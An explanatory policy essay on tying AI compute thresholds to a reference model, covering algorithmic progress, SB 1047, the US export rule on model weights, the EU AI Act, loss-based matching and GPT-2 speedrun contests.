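# When does a new AI model match a reference model? Defining capability equivalence for compute thresholds

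## Why a compute threshold might be tied to a reference model

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal or policy duties apply to an AI model. These duties typically include notifying a government, testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and several American laws and bills set theirs at 10^26.

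As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a model can fall below a fixed compute threshold and still be as capable as the models lawmakers meant the threshold to cover. One proposal would tie the threshold to a named reference model and set it at the amount of computation a developer currently needs to match that model's capability. Most of the difficulty is in defining when a new model matches the reference model.

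### What regulators count

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips about a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation alone would have cost roughly $70 million in 2024.

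*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. Training compute suits such a rule because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Duties such as guarding the model against theft can therefore begin before the model is trained. A cloud company can also check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data. Test scores have neither advantage, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer who wants to escape a rule can build a model that does badly on the test and well at everything else.

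Compute is a convenient measure, but it is only indirectly related to harm. It correlates with a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Heim and Koessler consider each of these links loose, and they want compute thresholds used only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

People also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A reference-model rule can use either convention, as long as it applies the same one to every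 model in the comparison.

### How a fixed number drifts

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms, data or training methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. The curve slopes upward, and a better method shifts it to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute and the same compute yields more capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both effects. A fixed compute threshold is a vertical line on this graph, and as methods improve, the curve crosses that line at a higher capability.

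How fast required compute falls is very uncertain. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes training after pretraining. McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed a threshold of 10^25, adding that one based on capability might make sense later.

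David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover developers of much weaker systems (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's figures imply a smaller gap, at least for Claude. Anthropic's proposal would also apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Still, Sacks's objection points to a problem with any threshold set by hand, because no one can show that it is too low or too high until someone states which capability it stands for.

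### Ways to move the line

To keep a threshold up to date, lawmakers can set a number and tell officials to revise it, as the EU and the former US executive order on AI did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU also allows officials to designate a smaller model directly. Alternatively, lawmakers can write a rule that changes the number automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of it. That threshold rises as developers spend more, so it continues to cover whoever is at the frontier. A reference-model rule lowers the threshold over time, because it covers everyone who has reached a level of capability that somebody once judged to matter.

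*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, argues for the second kind of rule. It rejects capability tests as the direct trigger for a pause because no set of tests covers every risk, but it recommends using them to recalibrate the compute threshold as methods improve. Developers could still check before training whether a model would exceed the threshold.

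There are reasons to hesitate before tying a threshold to a reference model. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If society gets better at coping with models of a given capability, those models become less risky, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. A falling threshold also covers more and smaller developers, who are less able to bear the duties and harder for a regulator to monitor. Nor is there a lower limit on how far the threshold could fall. *The Closing Window* considers the case in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, when governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

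### The rule as a formula

At date t, the threshold is the smallest training compute with which current methods give a score no lower than the reference model's score minus a margin:

```
T(t) = min { C : S(C, t) ≥ R − m }
```

- T(t) is the threshold in force at date t, in FLOP.
- C is an amount of training compute, in FLOP.
- S(C, t) is the score that a model reaches when its developer spends C on training and uses the methods available at date t.
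- R is the reference model's score on the same test.
- m is the margin, the distance below the reference at which a score still counts as a match.

For a measure on which lower is better, such as loss, the candidate's score must be no higher than the reference's score plus m.

The formula uses only the reference model's score, not its training compute. A reference model trained with far more compute than necessary would therefore give the same threshold as an efficiently trained one with the same score.

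"Methods available at date t" leaves open whose methods count. Epoch AI stresses that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A threshold based on the best methods anywhere will cover some developers whose models fall short of the reference, while one based on typical methods can let the most efficient developers match the reference without reaching the threshold.

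### Five choices inside the word "match"

To put numbers into the formula, a regulator has to settle five things.

1. The measure. Candidates include loss on text outside the training data, a combined score on a basket of benchmarks, and tests of dangerous capability. They can disagree badly. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, who credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. By loss the two models match; by capability score o3 is well ahead.
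2. The reference model. Its score R sets the height of the bar, so a stronger reference means a higher threshold and fewer models under regulation.
3. The test conditions. Prompting, tools and fine-tuning all affect a score, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Running time matters too. A model that computes for longer before it answers may score higher with no extra training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to that kind of computation.
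4. The margin. With a margin of zero, a candidate that misses the reference score by one question is no match. A wide margin pulls the threshold down and brings in weaker models.
5. The date of comparison. A regulator could run a periodic test, at intervals, to set one number for everyone, or a model-by-model test for each new arrival. If required compute falls tenfold a year, a number that is six months old is already about three times too high. Someone also has to decide whether the reference keeps the score it had at release or gets a retest with today's prompting and tools.

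### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train. Two years later, a regulator estimates the least compute needed to match it and gets 10^25 FLOP on one measure and 3 × 10^25 FLOP on another. Three developers are planning training runs of 6 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Line stays at 10^26 | First measure: 10^25 | Second measure: 3 × 10^25 |
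|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 | not covered | covered | not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 | not covered | covered | covered |

The old threshold covers none of the three developers. Both new thresholds cover the largest run and exclude the smallest, so the choice of measure affects only the middle developer. Before that developer's model exists, the choice determines whether the developer will be covered.

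The gap between the two thresholds also grows over time. The first measure implies that required compute fell about 3.2-fold a year, and the second implies about 1.8-fold. If both rates held for another two years, the thresholds would be 10^24 and about 9 × 10^24, and the gap would have grown from threefold to ninefold.

### Effective compute

The same rule can also be stated in terms of effective compute, which is the training compute that older methods would have needed to reach a model's measured performance. Epoch AI defines it as the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats Anthropic's example, in which three times the compute, used three times as efficiently, gives a ninefold increase in effective compute.

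If the reference was about as efficient as methods allowed in its day and the margin is zero, the threshold is the reference's training compute divided by g, the factor by which the compute needed to match it has since fallen. A candidate crosses that threshold exactly when its effective compute, which is g times its training compute, reaches the reference's 10^26 FLOP. A reference-model rule is therefore a fixed threshold on effective compute, and it appears to move only because developers count in ordinary FLOP. In the example, g is 10 on the first measure and about 3.3 on the second. The middle run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^26 on the first measure, which is above the threshold, and about 6.7 × 10^25 on the second, which is below it.

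The value of effective compute therefore depends on the measure of performance used. Heim and Koessler describe it as a relative metric, for example four times GPT-4's effective compute, judged by test loss. In 2024 they advised regulators against using it, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure it. Epoch AI adds that g may depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment it reports, the advantage of a modern design over an older one grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A regulator would need to know g at the reference model's level of capability, and an estimate from small experiments could be far off.

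### The AlexNet measurement

In modern AI, the practice of holding performance constant and measuring the fall in compute dates back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper's figures are now out of date and concern image recognition, but its method is essentially the one a reference-model rule uses.

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet as their reference, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. AlexNet's five top-ranked labels included the right one for 79.1% of the pictures. Hernandez and Brown took later networks, mostly from public code, and trained each until it did at least as well. They calculated the compute this took by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in a pass through the data and the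 number of passes. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Over the seven years, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown also combined this trend with the growth in computing budgets. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency improved 25-fold over the same period, so they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. They label that estimate as more speculative than the rest.

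Several details of this measurement bear on the five choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the other 28 added only 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A margin of 0.3 points therefore corresponds to nearly a third of AlexNet's training compute. Changing the size of the training adjustments on a smoother schedule often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. In machine translation, the same method gave a 61-fold gain in three years, a much faster rate than in image recognition.

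Hernandez and Brown could train the networks themselves and measure how much compute each one needed to reach the target performance. A regulator cannot do that for a reference model of 10^26 FLOP, because each run would cost tens of millions of dollars. It has to infer the compute needed for a match from the models that developers happen to have built, and laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. If nobody has disclosed the most efficient matching model, the official threshold will be too high.

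## Laws that have defined a match with a reference model

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the January 2025 US export rule on AI model weights and the EU's AI Act all make a legal duty depend on whether one model is as capable as another. Each describes its reference model rather than naming one, and small differences in the description determine whether the threshold falls or rises over time.

### California's similarity clause

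Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to put safeguards in place, including the ability to shut the model down. The definition of a covered model changed several times before the bill reached the governor.

thezvi's blog post *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes the definition as Wiener introduced it. The definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Industry practice and standard-setting organisations were to determine what counted as similar. The definition also covered models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability", so failing one test would not have exempted a model.

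Taken literally, the words "in 2024" limited the compute test to models trained in that year. A model trained in 2025 with ten times as much compute would have been covered only through the comparison with a reference model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to its analysis of the March 20 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that the words had been left in by mistake during earlier redrafting. Wiener had agreed to delete them from Section 22602(f)(1).

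The deletion removed the date from only one of the definition's two paragraphs. In the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), paragraph (f)(1) sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with no date. Paragraph (f)(2), the similarity clause, keeps the date. It covers a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The date stayed until the whole clause was removed in June, which is why commentators writing after the Judiciary Committee's footnote still described a 2024 reference.

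The date in the clause fixes the reference score R at whatever 10^26 FLOP could achieve with the methods of 2024. If the compute needed to reach R falls threefold a year, the slowest rate in the range that *The Closing Window* collected, the similarity clause would cover models above about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

If Wiener had removed "in 2024" from both paragraphs, the natural comparison would be with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP today, and the reference would improve as fast as the candidates do. A developer using ordinary current methods needs 10^26 FLOP to match what those methods achieve with 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. The clause would still cover a developer with unusually good methods, but it would otherwise add little to the compute test beside it.

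### A reference that nobody had built

A more basic difficulty with the similarity clause was that no reference model existed to test. In its June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to extrapolate the reference model's score from smaller models and, because the clause was based on expected performance, also forecast the score of its own untrained model.

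The bill set no margin for "similar" and named no benchmarks. The April text asked for those "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models", and no longer had standard-setting organisations decide. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relayed the complaint that this was too vague. In February, thezvi, a sympathetic close reader, took the clause to cover any model as good as the current state of the art, and counted at most three that might qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. If the Assembly committee's estimate was right, this reading set the threshold too low, because those models used about a tenth of the compute of the level the bill described.

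The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, objected that the clause would reach startups as well as large companies, because it applied to any model with the same performance, however little compute was used to train it. The reply was that no model with openly available weights came anywhere near that performance. This was a fair answer in early 2024, but if the reference stays fixed, Ball's objection gets stronger every year as the compute needed to match it falls.

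### The limited duty exemption

SB 1047 contained another comparison, which released models from duties. Wiener first called it a "positive safety determination" and in April renamed it the "limited duty exemption". Before training, a developer could claim the exemption for a covered model if two things were true of it:

- It would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks.
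- It would not have greater general capability than that comparison model.

The comparison model had to be either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had the exemption. Hazardous capabilities meant the ability to make mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or similar harms significantly easier. One exempt model could therefore be used to exempt another, but each new model had to score below the one before it, so scores could not rise from one exemption to the next.

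The exemption set a much stricter test for benchmark scores than the similarity clause did. A candidate that did worse than its comparison model on nineteen benchmarks and better on the twentieth would not have qualified. Under the California Legislature's April text, trailing a stronger model helped only if that model was itself exempt or plainly harmless, so the exemption was narrower than thezvi's description of it as automatic for any model behind the frontier.

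The developer made the determination itself and certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made a good-faith error could stay within the law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it met the other duties. thezvi saw several ways for the comparison to fail. For example, if an earlier developer has tuned its model to do well on benchmarks, a later developer that doesn't do the same can score lower and claim the exemption for a more capable model.

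Opponents objected to the timing. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer cannot assess a model before training it and could not train it before assessing it. The second claim was overstated, because a developer without the exemption could still train the model once it had the required safeguards in place, and could seek the exemption afterwards based on tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist. It also thought that a bill based on the assumption that models above a certain size are risky should not exempt some of them completely. Its June amendments removed the exemption.

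### From similarity to cost

The similarity clause was also gone by the June 5 version of the California Legislature's text. That version defined a covered model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and whose compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

In June, thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* pointed out that this reversed the direction of the rule. As computation gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it each year, so the smallest covered training run grows. The post cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, the same as Heim and Koessler's figure, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At $70 million, the cost test already set the minimum size of a covered run, because $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

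The table below shows how much the versions could have diverged if the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year and the price of computation, starting at $70 million per 10^26 operations, halved every two years. It leaves out the bill's inflation adjustment.

| Year | Similarity clause with "in 2024" (FLOP) | Similarity clause without a date (FLOP) | Compute and cost test (FLOP) |
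|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

By 2028 the thresholds set by the dated similarity clause and the cost test differ by a factor of more than 400. Other assumptions would change the size of the gap, but the two thresholds move in opposite directions as long as methods improve and computation gets cheaper.

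The Assembly committee recognized that a fixed threshold of 10^26 could go out of date. It thought a 10^25 model might one day be capable of critical harm, and that 10^26 models might prove harmless. Its amendments let a state body reset the compute threshold from 2027, in light of technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. The California Legislature's final text gives this power to the Government Operations Agency, subject to a board's approval.

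That power was much more useful for raising the compute threshold than for lowering it, because the agency could not change the $100 million test. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 would cost $7 million, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the legislature might have to act again if dangerous models became cheaper.

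Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The discarded similarity clause would have partly met that objection by covering smaller models with the same general performance, but it would not have covered a specialised model that was dangerous in one field and mediocre on common benchmarks.

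### The US export rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. It added an entry called 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The entry did not cover weights that a developer had already published.

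The most advanced published model also served as a reference. Note 2 to the entry exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to build one as capable as that published model, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The Bureau reasoned that an adversary has no incentive to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download.

With N for the number of operations in Note 2 and C for the operations used to train a closed model, the rule comes to this:

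```
controlled if C ≥ max(10^26, N)
```

The threshold could never fall below 10^26 operations. It would rise above that once somebody published a model that took more than 10^26 operations to match. In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no published model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption had no practical effect at first.

Note 2 is more explicit than the California bill about whose training methods count. N depends on the most efficient published methods. But the note provides that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on the exemption once they had it.

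Suppose that matching the best published model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a year later better published methods reduce this to 10^26. N stays at 3 × 10^26. A developer using the new methods and just under 3 × 10^26 operations would have nearly three times the compute needed to match the published model, so it could export the weights of a clearly stronger model without a licence. A provision meant to give exporters certainty would have loosened the control whenever training methods improved.

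### Less powerful, or trained with less?

The Bureau described the exemption in two ways. In the preamble, which explains the rule's purpose, it wrote that closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model" needed no licence. That wording compares two models' abilities, whereas Note 2, the operative text, compares the operations used to train one model with an estimate of the operations needed to match another.

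The two versions give different results for developers that are unusually efficient or inefficient. Suppose N is again 3 × 10^26. If a company uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model weaker than the best published one, it may export the weights without a licence under the preamble's wording, but it needs a licence under the note. If another company uses secret methods to train a model stronger than any published one with 2 × 10^26 operations, its weights are controlled under the preamble's wording but not under the note.

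The efficient company is the more serious problem, because the Bureau expected such companies to exist. It explained in the same preamble that open models lagged behind closed ones partly because closed developers had proprietary methods that got more capability from the same amount of computation.

An exporter could establish that its model fell within the exemption by classifying the model itself or by asking the Bureau for a ruling. If it classified the model itself, it could rely on guidance from the Bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if these had been published. In practice exporters would have relied mainly on the government opinions, because an exporter knows its own C but has no special knowledge of N, which is an estimate of what a hypothetical training run would need. The rule did not list the benchmarks, set the weights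 for combining them or fix the conditions for running them.

The Bureau was far more detailed about C. It counted fine-tuning as well as pretraining. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used data generated by a single unpublished model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data and on training the model that generated it. This rule, which had no equivalent in the California definition, kept companies from avoiding the threshold by training a large model and then using its outputs to train a smaller one with little compute.

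Exporters were to comply from May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not remove the text from the regulations, which requires a formal notice in the Federal Register, but it meant that the licence requirement for model weights never took effect in practice and nobody had to calculate N.

### The EU's "most advanced" models

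Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Under Article 51, a model counts as having them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider successfully argues otherwise.

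The definition has no date, and the straightforward reading is that the reference models change over time. The most advanced models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2024, so a model that matched the most advanced ones when the Act became law no longer does. On this reading, the class contains only the models at or near the frontier at any given time, and an unchanged model can drop out of it when competitors overtake it.

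The 10^25 presumption does not fit that reading well. It stays fixed until the European Commission changes it, and it covers older and weaker models as well as the leaders. If EconoTimes's figure for leading models is right, a threshold set at the compute needed to match them with ordinary methods would be far higher. The word "recorded" gives some support to a different reading, that lawmakers meant the capabilities already on record when they wrote the Act. Under that reading, a compute number chosen for the models of that time makes more sense.

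Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The thresholds would need to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to keep covering a fixed level of capability, but rise as hardware gets cheaper if the aim is to cover only the frontier. Until someone settles what the reference is, the Commission can justify either raising or lowering them.

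The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to sort models quickly, but lets the Commission override the result in either direction based on a model's capabilities. This gives the Commission more ways to decide individual cases than California or the Bureau would have had. Article 51 allows an assessment with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose model is above that threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

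### Similarly safe or safer

A more precise comparison appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, the provider need not have independent outside evaluators test it. Like California's limited duty exemption, this comparison reduces the duties on a model the law already covers.

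A model can serve as the safe reference only if it meets three conditions. It must have gone through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, or have been on the market before the code was published. The provider must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards to compare it with the new model, which in practice favours the provider's own earlier models. And there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

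The provider then compares the candidate with the reference separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, none of the candidate's scores may exceed the reference's by more than a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. Where measurements or information are uncertain, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

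Several of these conditions fix weaknesses in the Californian exemption. The provider can compare scores from a finished model, so it does not have to forecast them. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a model's safety in chemistry does not count when its cyberattack risk is assessed. Low benchmark scores are not enough if the provider knows of another reason for concern. The code also allows small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, which SB 1047 did not. Such increases could add up over a series of models, so it is important that a new reference model must have been through a full assessment.

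Under the code, the provider still chooses the benchmarks and makes the initial judgment. The code's comparison also cannot supply the definition missing from Article 3(64), because it tests whether a model is no more dangerous than one already judged acceptable. A model could be as capable overall as the most advanced models and still pass that test for a particular risk.

The table compares the provisions that determine which models each law covers. It shows the five choices required to define a match and who makes the decision.

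| Choice | SB 1047 similarity clause (April 2024) | Export rule, Note 2 | EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Expected performance on common general benchmarks | Operations needed to match an aggregate of widely used benchmarks | Capabilities, judged with technical tools and benchmarks; presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Reference model | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | The most advanced published model | The most advanced general-purpose models |
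| Test conditions | Not specified | Not specified | "Appropriate" tools and methods |
| Margin | "Similar", with no number | None stated | None stated |
| Date of comparison | Before training, against a fixed 2024 level | When classifying a model for export; N does not fall as methods improve | Undated definition; the Commission can revise the compute number |
| Who decides | The developer | The exporter, using government guidance, or the Bureau | The Commission, after notification or on its own initiative |

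## Equal loss on held-out text

One way to define a match is by held-out loss, a model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on. The best argument for this measure is that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted simple curves to three model designs and got an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Benchmark scores are less regular. Weak models guess at random on a hard exam and strong ones get nearly everything right, so the scores can't be used to tell two weak models or two strong models apart. Loss can be used to compare models of any size, from tiny ones to the largest. It is also easy to measure, since one pass over a text yields hundreds of thousands of separate predictions and nobody has to grade an answer. A regulator also does not have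 to decide how much weight to give each subject, such as algebra or chemistry.

AI companies have used loss in their own safety rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, and gave loss as an example of how to track that growth. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at each doubling. Both companies have since revised these documents. An error in converting loss to effective compute would only have shifted the date of a company's test, whereas in a law it would change which developers have legal duties.

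### From loss to a threshold

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The model's loss on a text is the average over all positions, so a loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 27.

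Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β        with C ≈ 6 × N × D
```

- L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because no one can predict text perfectly.
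- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs.

If a developer always divides compute optimally between N and D, loss depends only on compute, and a regulator can calculate how much compute a given loss requires. With one published set of constants, Gundlach and colleagues get C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. Halving the gap between L and the irreducible loss of 1.69 then takes about 90 times as much compute.

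To find a threshold, a regulator needs the curve for current methods and the reference model's loss. Here are two invented curves:

```
reference's methods:   L = 1.60 + 0.40 × (C / 10^26)^(−0.1)
current methods:       L = 1.60 + 0.36 × (C / 10^26)^(−0.1)
```

A reference model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss of 2.00. Current methods reach the same loss when C / 10^26 equals (0.36 / 0.40)^10, which is about 0.35, so the threshold is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 10% cut in the reducible part of the loss, from 0.40 to 0.36, lowers the threshold by almost two thirds.

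The exponent of 0.1 magnifies errors in the same way. A margin of 0.01, half a percent of the reference's loss, lowers the threshold to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold also depends on the irreducible loss, E, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the regulator knows the exponent but has seen current methods used only at 10^24 FLOP, where they give a loss of 2.17. An estimate of 1.60 for E gives the correct threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while an estimate of 1.50 gives 1.9 × 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates of E, from various datasets, that range from 1.68 to 2.01.

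### Tokenizers and test texts

Developers split text into tokens differently, and this makes loss per token useless for comparing their models. A tokenizer with longer tokens produces fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. The remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

```
bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)
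```

A model with a higher loss per token can still predict a text better if it splits the text into fewer tokens. Suppose one model splits a million-byte text into 250,000 tokens and has a loss of 2.00 nats per token, or 0.72 bits per byte. A second model that splits the same text into 200,000 tokens with a loss of 2.40 nats per token has a lower loss per byte, at 0.69 bits.

Even with the conversion, a regulator has to choose which text to use. A model trained mostly on code and scientific papers may beat the reference on a sample of code and lose to it on a sample of web prose, so the two samples would give different thresholds. Choosing the text therefore requires a judgement about which kinds matter, just as choosing tasks does. The regulator could mix many kinds of text, but it would then have to choose the proportions. No candidate can have trained on newly written text, but such text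 favours the model trained on more recent news.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* treats this as a reason to abandon loss when models have different training data. The study trained models that combined recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At that scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If those proportions held for large models, a loss rule would be least reliable for improvements in data, the larger source of progress. They may not hold, since small models have little capacity to waste and gain more from careful filtering. One commenter replied that the study should have used a form of perplexity, which is loss expressed as an equivalent number of equally likely choices.

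### Two definitions of reaching GPT-2

Hobbyists and researchers have been running small versions of a reference-model rule in public. In two contests, they compete to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as quickly as possible on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The NanoGPT speedrun, hosted by Modded-NanoGPT, sets a target loss. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project sets a target score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

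| | NanoGPT speedrun, small track | nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | The original largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Target | Loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text | CORE score above 0.256525 |
| Training data | Fixed | Open to change |
| Starting time | 45 minutes (May 2024) | 3.04 hours (January 2026) |
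| Record | 77.34 seconds (June 2026) | 1.65 hours (March 2026) |

The June record comes from Wang (2026), who describes it as AI-for-AI work, and the March record comes from RepoPilot. Progress on the speedrun now comes in small steps. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous record, after dozens of failed experiments.

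Neither contest requires a new model to match the original GPT-2's loss. The speedrun's target of 3.28 is the loss that Karpathy's replication of GPT-2 reached on FineWeb. nanochat's target is the original model's benchmark score, and it lists no loss for that model.

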